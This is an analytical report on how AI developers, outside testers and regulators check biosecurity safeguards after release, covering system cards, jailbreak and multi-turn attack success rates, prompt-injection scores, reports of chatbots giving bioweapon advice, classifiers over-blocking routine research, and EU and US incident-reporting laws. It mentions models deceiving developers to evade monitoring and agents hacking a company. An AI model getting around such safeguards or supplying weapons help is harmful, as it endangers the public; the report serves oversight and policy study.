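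That may explain why Opus 5.5 has stronger protection than CB-1 alone would require. Anthropic gave it the expanded biology safeguards of Fable 5 and 5.1, which restrict dual-use research as well as help with weapons. This closes a gap in Opus 5, whose classifier let a user draft a grant application for work with live viruses.

The gap remains in Anthropic's cheaper models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which have the narrower safeguards of Opus 5. Anthropic justifies this for Sonnet 5.5 by estimating that the model is no better than Opus 5 at helping with new weapons. But in its entry for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic places that model "below" Opus 5 and "well below" a group that includes Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that Sonnet 5.5 is stronger than Opus 5. The wording may just be loose, but if it is accurate, Anthropic's justification is weaker than it appears. In either case, a scientist whom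 Opus 5.5 blocks could try Sonnet 5.5, which has the same safeguards that let the grant application through.

Anthropic ran the capability tests in the summary without the safeguards it adds to its products. This is the right way to measure what the model can do, and it avoids some of the difficulties with refusals, but the results provide no evidence about the expanded classifiers. The best public evidence on Anthropic's biology classifiers is its January 2026 research, which tested them on other models before the company expanded them.

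### The two reports compared

The table covers biology unless otherwise noted. The right-hand column describes Anthropic's summary, which refers readers to the full card for complete results, so a blank in that column is not evidence that Anthropic didn't run the test.

| | OpenAI's card for Astra | Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability finding | High, not Critical | CB-1, not CB-2 |
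| Layer tested | Model alone, monitors, and the safeguarded system | Model without product safeguards |
| Testers | OpenAI, SecureBio and four private companies | Anthropic and expert red-teamers, on capability |
| Time spent attacking safeguards | 200,000 GPU-hours for part of the automated work in biology and cybersecurity, no human hours | Not given |
| Jailbreaks found | None that met the criteria by the four companies, and an unstated number by OpenAI in cybersecurity | Not given |
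| Harmless requests refused | 2.2% by the model alone, 4.7% in SecureBio's test | Not given |
| Misuse figures from live use | None | None |
| Later corrections | Health scores and alignment tests, nothing on biological safeguards | None listed |

The cards lack figures from live use partly because a developer that publishes a card on launch day has no record yet of how the public uses the model. But it has months of experience with the previous model. OpenAI could have reported how many accounts it had banned for biological misuse of GPT-5.6, how many jailbreaks outsiders had confirmed, and how long the fixes took. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes how it reviews and bans accounts but gives no numbers.

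### What developers publish later

OpenAI added six entries to the change log of the Astra card in September. On the 9th, it clarified its alignment tests and removed a chart. On the 22nd, it corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly, noted that it had updated some alignment tests, and added GPT-6 Sol and Luna. On the 29th, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

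Dated corrections like these are useful because they show which numbers have changed and why. Anthropic makes them too. In the Claude Opus 4.6 card, it reports rerunning a set of problems after answers had leaked, and eight of the eleven remained correct.

But a change log of this kind records changes to the document. OpenAI could retrain a biology monitor or move its blocking threshold without needing to correct the card. A log of changes to the safeguards would serve readers better. It could list each important change with its date, the reason in general terms, and whether the developer had repeated its tests.

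The comparison figures in OpenAI's system card also vary. In the main part of the card, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around an automatic safety check in 5% of trials. In the appendix, the figure is 7.3% because OpenAI had slightly updated the test. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Comparing models' scores within one card is therefore a better way to track progress than taking each model's score from a different card.

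Anthropic's Risk Reports can go further than a change log, because the company uses them to revise its conclusions about risk. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" for the risk from models acting in ways it did not intend. It said it was less certain because companies had recently disclosed incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic made the change because of these events after release, not because of an error in an earlier card.

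The same approach would suit biology. If investigators found that scientists were getting more help than the tests had predicted, the company could explain in a Risk Report whether it had changed its view of CB-1 or CB-2. The public doesn't get the whole document, however; Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links to a redacted version of the August report.

### What to withhold

OpenAI says the account of safeguards in the Astra card summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which it keeps private because it thinks some details could help attackers. Its leaders used the internal report to decide that the safeguards were good enough for release, so the public can't check that decision against all the evidence behind it.

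Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. OpenAI tests its biological safeguards against three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker. Publishing the scenarios would reveal which steps the company considers hardest and where it expects trouble. Publishing a breakdown of the monitors' errors by topic could be just as harmful. If a monitor caught 99% of dangerous requests in one area and 70% in another, an attacker would know to focus on the second.

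Overall error rates and testing hours reveal far less. Repair times are a harder case, because knowing that a developer usually needs two weeks to fix a jailbreak would help someone plan how to use the jailbreak, but it would also help the public judge whether the developer's promise of a rapid response is credible. Anthropic has already published a target for its own repairs.

The developer alone decides which details are sensitive, so outsiders can't tell whether it withheld a figure because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing. OpenAI partly addresses this by showing its scenarios to selected third parties for feedback. If those reviewers published even a short verdict on whether the scenarios were realistic and the tests thorough, readers wouldn't have to rely solely on the company's word, and attackers would learn nothing useful.

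### What a common standard would need

Developers could also agree on what to report. In September, OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's rating framework has the same aim. If every developer used the same scale, a claim that testers had found no serious jailbreaks would mean roughly the same thing in every card. But a severity scale doesn't show how hard the testers looked, so a reporting standard would also have to cover the testers' hours, attempts and access.

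The companies' results on prompt injection are hard to compare. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack an AI agent that reads it. Both companies report the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts on tests from the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra, and Anthropic reports 1.0% for Opus 5.5. The attacks may differ, since OpenAI describes a set of 1,810 attacks from two rounds of a competition, while Anthropic describes a benchmark that Gray Swan created with the British and American government testers. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on, whereas Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without its extra protections.

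For biology, a standard would have to specify at least which layers are switched on, how to score refusals, and which requests count as harmless. SecureBio's test already does some of this, because it measures how often a system answers harmful requests and how often the same system refuses harmless ones. If SecureBio ran it on the public versions of Astra and Opus 5.5 and published both results, readers could compare the two companies' safeguards directly. They would still need to know whether the requests SecureBio expects a model to refuse are the ones each company was trying to block.

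## Tests of released models by outsiders

Developers decide what goes into their system cards, but outside testers can publish what a developer would leave out and may try attacks that its staff never considered. However, their results are hard to reconcile with the developers'. In Anthropic's 2025 public demonstration, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and found one universal jailbreak. Britain's AI Security Institute found one in a well-defended system in just over seven hours.

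In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies attributes much of the confusion to companies defending their models far better on some subjects than on others. His team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biology and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. A system card can therefore accurately report strong resistance to biological misuse in the same week that people post real examples of the model writing something toxic.

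Outside tests also differ in which product they cover, whether its classifiers are running, who judges the answers and what the judges compare them with. Four efforts from 2025 and 2026 show how much these choices matter.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The report also compares the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in ten minutes but needed more than seven hours for the second's, roughly 40 times as long.

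The two times measure different kinds of work. The expert broke the first system with an attack that was already public, so the ten minutes don't include the time its inventor spent developing it. For the second system, the expert had to develop a new attack. If someone published that attack, the next person might also need only ten minutes, unless the developer had fixed the weakness.

Each of these times is also a single result, and another expert might have taken three hours or thirty. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

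Taken literally, one success in seven hours is about 143 per 1,000 hours, more than 500 times the rate in Anthropic's demonstration. The attackers differed, and the systems may have too. Davies's team looks for jailbreaks every day, and it had inside knowledge of the monitors when it tested ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Anthropic's demonstration was open to anyone, and most participants gave up early. A crowd's average is a poor guide to what its best member can do, and vice versa. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert did.

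One of the institute's findings weakens Anthropic's argument that jailbreaks usually make a model's answers worse. The institute says its universal jailbreaks reliably produce forbidden information that is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. Skilled attackers can apparently avoid most of the loss in quality. However, the institute cautions that its comparison of the two systems measures only whether the model complied, not whether the information was correct or usable by a novice.

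The institute doesn't always test the product the public gets, because developers sometimes give it a pre-release version or one with different safeguards. The report also doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell which product the seven-hour figure applies to or which classifiers were running.

The report shows how uneven safeguards are. Davies says his team takes about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some companies and about five hours for those from others. More capable models are not much harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

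### The experts' transcripts

In April 2026 the New York Times described more than a dozen chatbot conversations that biosecurity experts had shared with it (reprinted in The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, 2026). Google's Deep Research wrote 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin. ChatGPT declined to help model how biological material spreads through the air, but then modelled the spread of pollen over a large city.

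These conversations took place on products open to the public, so they test the whole system, including any classifiers the companies were running at the time. The article's most alarming case, however, comes from a test before release. An AI company had hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot, and it gave him a plan for a massacre. The company then added safeguards, which he considered insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company. Because he described the unreleased version, his account isn't evidence of how the public version would answer.

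The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, which is a better check than relying only on the people who had obtained them. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". But the article describes no comparison with what the people who obtained the transcripts could have found with a search engine. Those people also chose which conversations to share, so the transcripts prove that public chatbots gave such answers but not how often. A dozen alarming transcripts could come from fifty attempts or five thousand.

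Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, said that Anthropic had adjusted Claude to refuse questions about one threat to agriculture. When the Times tested this by asking about the threat, Claude refused but suggested continuing with an older version, which discussed it in detail. Anthropic said it had designed Claude to suggest older models because they are less likely to provide harmful information. Fable 5's fallback is based on the same reasoning.

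Google said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the one about the pandemic virus. The article mentions no outside check of that claim, but it cites another report, which found that Google's latest model was worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological questions.

### "Publicly available"

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google said its biologists had reviewed Esvelt's chats with an older version of Gemini and found the information public and harmless. OpenAI said the pollen answer did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was a difference between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act.

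Although much of the material is online, the experts say that finding it, choosing between options and combining them into a plan is a large part of the work, and that the chatbots did this for them. Relman said his chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, said that experienced attackers struggle less with making a virus than with turning it into a weapon, so logistical advice could help them even if they learned no new biology. The scientist who obtained the 8,000 words of instructions, and who asked the Times not to name him, found errors in them but thought they could still significantly help someone with malicious intent.

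The companies ask whether a fact is available elsewhere, while the experts ask how much more a person can do with a chatbot than without one, which is called uplift. Measuring uplift takes an experiment with a control group. The AI Security Institute ran one in which non-experts wrote a protocol, or set of laboratory instructions, for a virology experiment. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. Both groups could read the same public material, so its availability doesn't show that a chatbot adds nothing.

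Sanderford's point still holds, because writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared making a virus to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. The randomized laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant improvement in what novices could do. Palacios worries more about experienced people using AI, and trials with novices can't measure that risk.

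Police in the Indian state of Gujarat have arrested a doctor whom they accuse of trying to extract a lethal toxin for a terrorist attack. A lead investigator told the Times that the doctor had asked ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search for advice. OpenAI again replied that, according to public reports, the information the doctor wanted was already online.

### How to read an attack success rate

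Cisco, which sells security products and services, has published figures that look more precise. An attack success rate is the number of attacks that worked divided by the number tried. In May 2026, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, reported such rates for 15 closed models from five companies. They used both single prompts and attacks that ran over several turns of conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) and SiliconANGLE (2026) give some of the results:

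| Model | Success with a single prompt | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Anthropic's Claude models | Low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| Amazon's Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | | 88.3% |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | | 43.5% |

Real attackers keep trying after the first refusal, so a model's score on single prompts can make it look safer than it is. Conley and Chang say that the models rank differently on the two kinds of test.

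But the gap between the columns reflects more than persistence. An attacker with several turns can open with the single prompt, so extra turns should never make an attacker less successful. Yet the multi-turn rate for Nova 2 Lite is less than a quarter of its single-prompt rate, so the two tests must have differed in their attacks, their requests or their standard of success. Any attack success rate depends on the attacks used as well as on the model. One tester could correctly report 2% after trying a thousand old attacks on a model, and another could correctly report 60% after trying their ten best on the same model.

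Chance could easily explain some of the spread from 11% to 16% among the Claude models, but not the gap between Claude and Gemini. Cisco ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. If it divided them evenly, each model faced about 466 attacks in 97 conversations. For a true rate of 13%, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points if every attack were independent, and nearer 7 points if attacks in the same conversation tended to succeed or fail together.

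The two Grok rows come from the same model, and turning on its reasoning mode cut the success rate by about half. Help Net Security reports that reasoning is off by default, and that Conley and Chang found no public benchmark or model card showing this kind of difference. A success rate published without the model's settings may therefore describe a setup that the reader doesn't use.

A reader also needs to know what the tester counted as a success. Cisco scored the attacks under its own framework for AI security and safety. The success rate for the same conversations would be very different if a tester counted any discussion of a forbidden subject rather than only answers that a specialist considers dangerous.

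Cisco's biology result became public two months later, in the Wall Street Journal investigation that also described ChatGPT users asking about weapons. According to Digital Trends, Cisco's researchers got potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Digital Trends doesn't report the model versions, the number of attempts, the success rate or who judged the answers. The researchers seem to have used the public chatbots, so the live classifiers were probably on.

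Press coverage then combined the two tests. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, put the 88% in the same headline as biological weapons, so a reader could easily conclude that 88% of attempts to get weapons advice succeed. The figure comes from the general test in May and is for one setting of Grok, which isn't among the three chatbots that Digital Trends names in the biology test.

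The five-turn result is best read as proof that the safeguards can fail, but it doesn't show how often they do. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, told the Journal that developers can't fully protect any model against someone who keeps trying. The AI Security Institute's record supports her claim, although Cisco profits when customers believe a model's built-in protection isn't enough.

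### Moonshot's Kimi models

Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, reported a more complete failure. In July 2026 it jailbroke two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, which then gave advice on making biological weapons and assassinating people. Albanian Daily News' *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026) reprints the BBC's report of 29 September on the findings. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that once the jailbreak worked, Kimi would discuss any topic and suggest other harmful ones.

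If Garraghan is right that a single technique removed Kimi's restrictions on every subject, this failure was broader than those in the Times transcripts. But Mindgard hasn't shown that any of the answers would work. It says the safeguards should have stopped Kimi from discussing these subjects at all. That is a reasonable test of whether a model follows its developer's rules, but it doesn't measure uplift.

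Mindgard also believed that a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on its computing infrastructure and connect to the internet. This suggests that Mindgard tested a hosted version, where a classifier could have been active, though the BBC's report doesn't mention one.

Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and wrote again about a week later. On 12 September, 47 days after the first email, it published a blog post but withheld the key details of the technique. According to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked it for comment in September. Anthropic, by comparison, aims to strengthen its classifiers against a new jailbreak within days to weeks.

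Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny, and it is conducting an internal review. It also told Mindgard that its models had shown "a high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. This may well be true, but it doesn't contradict the finding, because a model could refuse 99% of plainly worded requests and still answer all of them after a jailbreak.

### Who checked, and who checked again

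| | AI Security Institute | Experts' transcripts | Cisco, biology test | Mindgard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Unnamed models, some before release | Mostly public chatbots | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm |
| Classifiers active | Varied, sometimes not those of the public version | Presumably those live at the time | Probably | Not reported |
| Judge of the answers | The institute | Seven outside experts | Not reported | Mindgard |
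| Baseline | A similar model without safeguards | None | None reported | None |
| Retest after a fix | No results in its report | A few questions from the Times | None reported | None yet |

The biggest gap is in the last row. A fix is unconfirmed until somebody tries the old attack again, preferably with variations. The institute reports its attacks to developers and works with them on repairs, but its report doesn't give times for the same system before and after a repair. The US government tested Fable 5 before and after it got a new classifier, which is a rare example of a retest, but Anthropic published no figures from those tests.

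All four have outside interests. Cisco and Mindgard sell protection against the kind of failure they report, the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, and the institute depends on developers for much of its access. A company that sells protection could reduce doubts about its motives by sharing its transcripts and technique in confidence with a tester that has nothing to sell. That tester could confirm the failure and later check whether the fix works.

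### When anyone can download the model

Even if Moonshot fixed the problem perfectly, the fix would reach only the versions it controls. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Moonshot can't see that copy's prompts, patch it or close its operator's account. The operator can also switch off any separate classifier and, as the AI Security Institute notes, cheaply remove the refusals trained into the model.

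Jailbreak tests therefore reveal less about the risk from open-weight models. In an earlier study of eight such models, Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as its single prompts, and more than 90% of the time against Mistral Large-2. A lower success rate would help businesses that build products on these models, but it would offer little protection against a determined attacker, who can remove the refusals instead of looking for a way around them.

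Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that open models could end up in the wrong hands but could also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the AI company used a Chinese open model to understand the attack. Woodward and Garraghan want more effort put into identifying and prosecuting people who misuse AI. That would be harder if those people used a downloaded copy of a model, because the developer would have no conversations to investigate.

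The danger depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In December 2025 the institute estimated the gap at four to eight months, using outside data on general ability rather than biology. If the gap were similar for biology, a closed model's safeguards would keep a dangerous ability from attackers for less than a year before an open model offered it without safeguards. The institute thinks the delay still gives governments and public-health bodies useful time to prepare.

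A developer can do the most useful checking before it releases the weights. It can modify its own model as an attacker with a realistic budget would, and measure whether the modified version can help with dangerous work. Passing such a test means that the model lacks the ability rather than just refusing requests. One way to build such a model is to remove dangerous material from the training data. The institute reports early evidence that this can work without harming useful abilities, but says it is still unclear how precise or effective the method is in practice.

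The result of such a test also becomes less reliable over time. Somebody may find a better way to modify the model two years later, or the computing needed may become ten times cheaper, and the developer can't recall the model. The developer of a closed model can change its classifiers in response that same week.

### Filters on hosted copies

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting service instead of downloading them. The service can run classifiers, keep logs and close accounts, and outsiders can test its safeguards much as they test ChatGPT's. An attacker can avoid these safeguards by choosing a less careful service or running a private copy, so the safeguards work mainly against people who lack the skill or equipment to do that.

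A hosting service that doesn't want to build its own classifier can use one that somebody else has released. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six of these on 73 biology tasks. LatchBio, a biology software company, had designed 33 of the tasks to be dangerous, often in ways that weren't obvious. The other 40 were routine research. Each classifier judged each task three times, and LatchBio took the majority verdict. It gives both error rates for four of the six:

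| Classifier | Dangerous tasks caught | Routine tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, strictest setting | 24% | More than half |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these classifiers, although LatchBio emphasises that most of them did no better on it than a coin flip. A classifier that let everything through would be right on the 40 routine tasks and so score 55%, close to the 58% of Llama Guard 4, the best performer. LatchBio also gives Nemotron a score of about 28%, but the error rates in the table imply about 52%. The two error rates are more informative, and none of the four classifiers does acceptably on both.

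Shieldstral, from the French developer Mistral, gives each request a score and lets the operator choose the score at which to start blocking. No threshold would have made it work well on this test, because when one dangerous task and one routine task were compared at random, it scored the dangerous one higher only about 41% of the time, less often than chance.

Some of the correct decisions also seem to have been lucky. Llama Guard 4 applied the category that covers biological weapons 34 times to routine research and only three times to dangerous tasks. It caught the dangerous tasks mostly under a category for misuse of computer code. Among routine tasks, the classifiers most often blocked those that mentioned a well-known disease or hazard, including malaria and Ebola. Fable 5's first biology classifier drew similar complaints.

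The test was hard for these classifiers. LatchBio acknowledges that most weren't built for detailed biology, and it fed them long stretches of raw genetic data, which made one produce gibberish. The test included only 33 dangerous tasks, so Llama Guard 4's true catch rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from about 59% to 87%. The classifiers might do much better on a blunt request for a weapon, which is what most novices would probably type.

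Closed models also did poorly on LatchBio's benchmark. In an earlier study, the company found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine scientific requests more often than dangerous ones. LatchBio couldn't tell whether the models or their classifiers were responsible, because outsiders see only that the service has blocked a request. With an open classifier, anyone can find the fault, retrain the classifier and run the same 73 tasks again.

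## What laws and voluntary agreements require after release

Most of the checking described so far was the developers' own choice. The European Union's AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois now limit that choice, or soon will. All four require developers to report certain kinds of harm, but none clearly requires them to report a broken safeguard if no harm has followed.

### The European code

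The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose effects could spread widely. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) turns those duties into detailed measures, and its Safety and Security chapter covers biological weapons. Signing the code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

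A developer that signs the code has to keep monitoring a model for as long as it is on the market. The code suggests methods such as bug bounties, watching public forums and privacy-preserving logs, but leaves the choice to the developer.

The developer also writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In it, the developer explains why the model's risks are acceptable and names foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The developer must update the report if it has good reason to think that something has materially undermined the justification. The code's examples include a serious incident, a material change in the model's abilities or tools, and a near miss, where a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise".

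Each update includes a dated log of what changed and why. The developer sends the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A log like this could contain answers to many of the questions that OpenAI's system card for Astra leaves open, but the public may never see it, because the developer has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

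Of the four regimes, the code has the strongest rules on outside testing. Independent evaluators must test the model as part of each full risk assessment, including whether its safeguards withstand attacks such as jailbreaking. The evaluators get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. The developer can skip outside testing if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any.

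After release, the developer also has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. It can't retaliate against them for publishing what they find, as long as they follow its disclosure rules. Those rules can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing the findings would materially increase the risk. Anthropic's bounty agreement is much stricter.

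Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information from developers, demand access to their models and order recalls. It isn't clear whether it has used any of these powers.

### Three similar state laws

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, is already in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but some of its duties start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

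The three laws share most of their wording. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model or a substantially modified version of one, they must also publish the results of their risk assessments, which they can do in a system card.

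After release, the main duty is to report a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define in the same four ways:

- Someone gains access to the model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- The developer loses control of the model, and death or injury results.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

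A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the listed causes.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. This gives some legal support to developers' usual defence that an answer was already public, though a plan that a chatbot pieced together from scattered facts may not exist elsewhere in a similar form. Showing that rival models give the same answer, as Anthropic did when it retested the Fable 5 jailbreak on weaker models, also wouldn't be enough for a developer to rely on the exclusion.

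| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California |
| What triggers a report | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or a serious cybersecurity breach | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident |
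| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same as California | Same as California |
| Who receives it | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
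| Whether the public sees it | The code doesn't require publication | Only in anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 | Only in anonymised yearly summaries, from 2028 | Only in anonymised yearly summaries, from 2029 |
| Whether outsiders must test the safeguards | Yes, with exceptions | No, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders were involved | Same as California | No, but auditors check compliance every year |

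The three state laws require one regular report, which covers large developers' internal use of their own models. Normally every three months, these developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. They do not have to send regular updates on how the public uses the models.

In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York has the same maximum for a first violation and allows up to $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company in this group, with revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the risk to its reputation may matter more.

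### What the Illinois auditors will check

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

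The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The law doesn't require the auditor to attack the safeguards. Suppose one developer's framework promises 500 hours of outside red-teaming before every release, and another's says only that it consults outside experts where appropriate. The auditor could find the first developer in breach for stopping after 400 hours and pass the second for making a few phone calls to experts. The audit therefore gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less.

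The audit may still catch a lot. For example, an auditor who reads the unredacted results could notice that a published summary left out a failed test, which no outsider can do now. The law is less clear about what state officials can see. It requires developers to give officials a redacted copy of the audit report, but it also exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from public-records requests, without explaining how they would get one.

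### A universal jailbreak with no known victim

To see how the rules work together, suppose a company with revenue above $500 million releases a model in January 2028. The model is powerful enough for all three state laws to apply, and the company has signed the European code. In March, a participant in its bug bounty finds a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to every test question about biological weapons. The company confirms the jailbreak, finds no sign that anyone has misused it, and retrains its classifier within nine days.

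In California, New York and Illinois, the company doesn't have to report anything, because the case meets none of the four definitions of an incident. Nobody has accessed or altered the model's parameters, no harm has resulted, and the company hasn't lost control of the model in a way that killed or injured anyone. The fourth definition requires the model to deceive its developer, but here a person deceived the model. New York's and Illinois's reporting deadlines start when a developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred, and a dangerous weakness alone is not an incident.

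The state laws could still affect the company in other ways:

- If its framework promises to repair universal jailbreaks within a week, it has broken the framework by taking nine days, and the state could seek a penalty. If the framework sets no deadline, there is nothing to enforce.
- The company can't make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Announcing in April that nobody had found a universal jailbreak would probably break this rule. It is unclear whether leaving an old web page with that claim online would count as making the statement.
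- Retraining the classifier might count as a substantial modification, which would require a new transparency report. The laws define a frontier model by its training and don't mention separate classifiers, so it probably wouldn't. Each large developer also describes in its own framework how it decides what is substantial.
- In California, an employee who assesses such risks could report the jailbreak to the attorney general if they reasonably believed it posed a specific and substantial danger to the public. The company couldn't punish them for it. This protection covers employees, so it wouldn't help the bounty participant who found the jailbreak.

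In Europe, the company almost certainly doesn't have to file a serious incident report. The code's deadlines cover deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious cybersecurity breaches. A jailbreak with no known victim doesn't fit any of these categories, unless the last is read very broadly. This is somewhat arguable because the code doesn't settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* points out.

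The jailbreak looks more like a near miss. A near miss doesn't need its own incident report, but it can require an updated Model Report if it materially undermines the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Whether it does depends on what the company wrote before the release. If the company justified the release by claiming that its classifiers resist universal jailbreaks, the jailbreak undermines that justification, and the company should tell the AI Office. If it wrote that it expected occasional universal jailbreaks and would fix each within two weeks, a jailbreak fixed in nine days fits the plan, and the company could reasonably decide not to update the report. Anthropic made the second kind of argument when it released Claude Opus 4.

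Even when the company has to update the report, the code requires only that it finish within a "reasonable" time. A routine update would be due in July, six months after the release, if the model was still among the company's most capable. But the company can skip that update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" (roughly, what its setup allows it to do) haven't changed. A newly discovered weakness in the safeguards doesn't make a model more capable, but an appendix lists vulnerability to guardrail removal under a heading that includes affordances, so the AI Office could argue that something had changed.

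The bounty participant's right to publish is also uncertain. The code's 30-day limit protects "independent external evaluators", who must not depend financially on the developer. A $25,000 prize probably doesn't make someone dependent, but a participant who has signed a non-disclosure agreement would take a risk by relying on that.

The outcome changes a great deal if somebody uses the jailbreak before the company fixes it:

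| What follows the jailbreak | EU code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known harm | Perhaps an updated Model Report | No report | No report |
| One person dies of poisoning | Report within 10 days | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| A biological attack kills more than 50 people | Report within 10 days | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |

The middle row matters because most of the dangerous requests in the Wall Street Journal's investigation of ChatGPT were about poisons. One death is far below the states' threshold of 50 casualties, even if the model clearly contributed to it. The state laws are also unclear about an attack that could have killed hundreds of people but killed five. The company could argue that the catastrophe never materialised, and a prosecutor could argue that the risk did materialise but luck limited the deaths.

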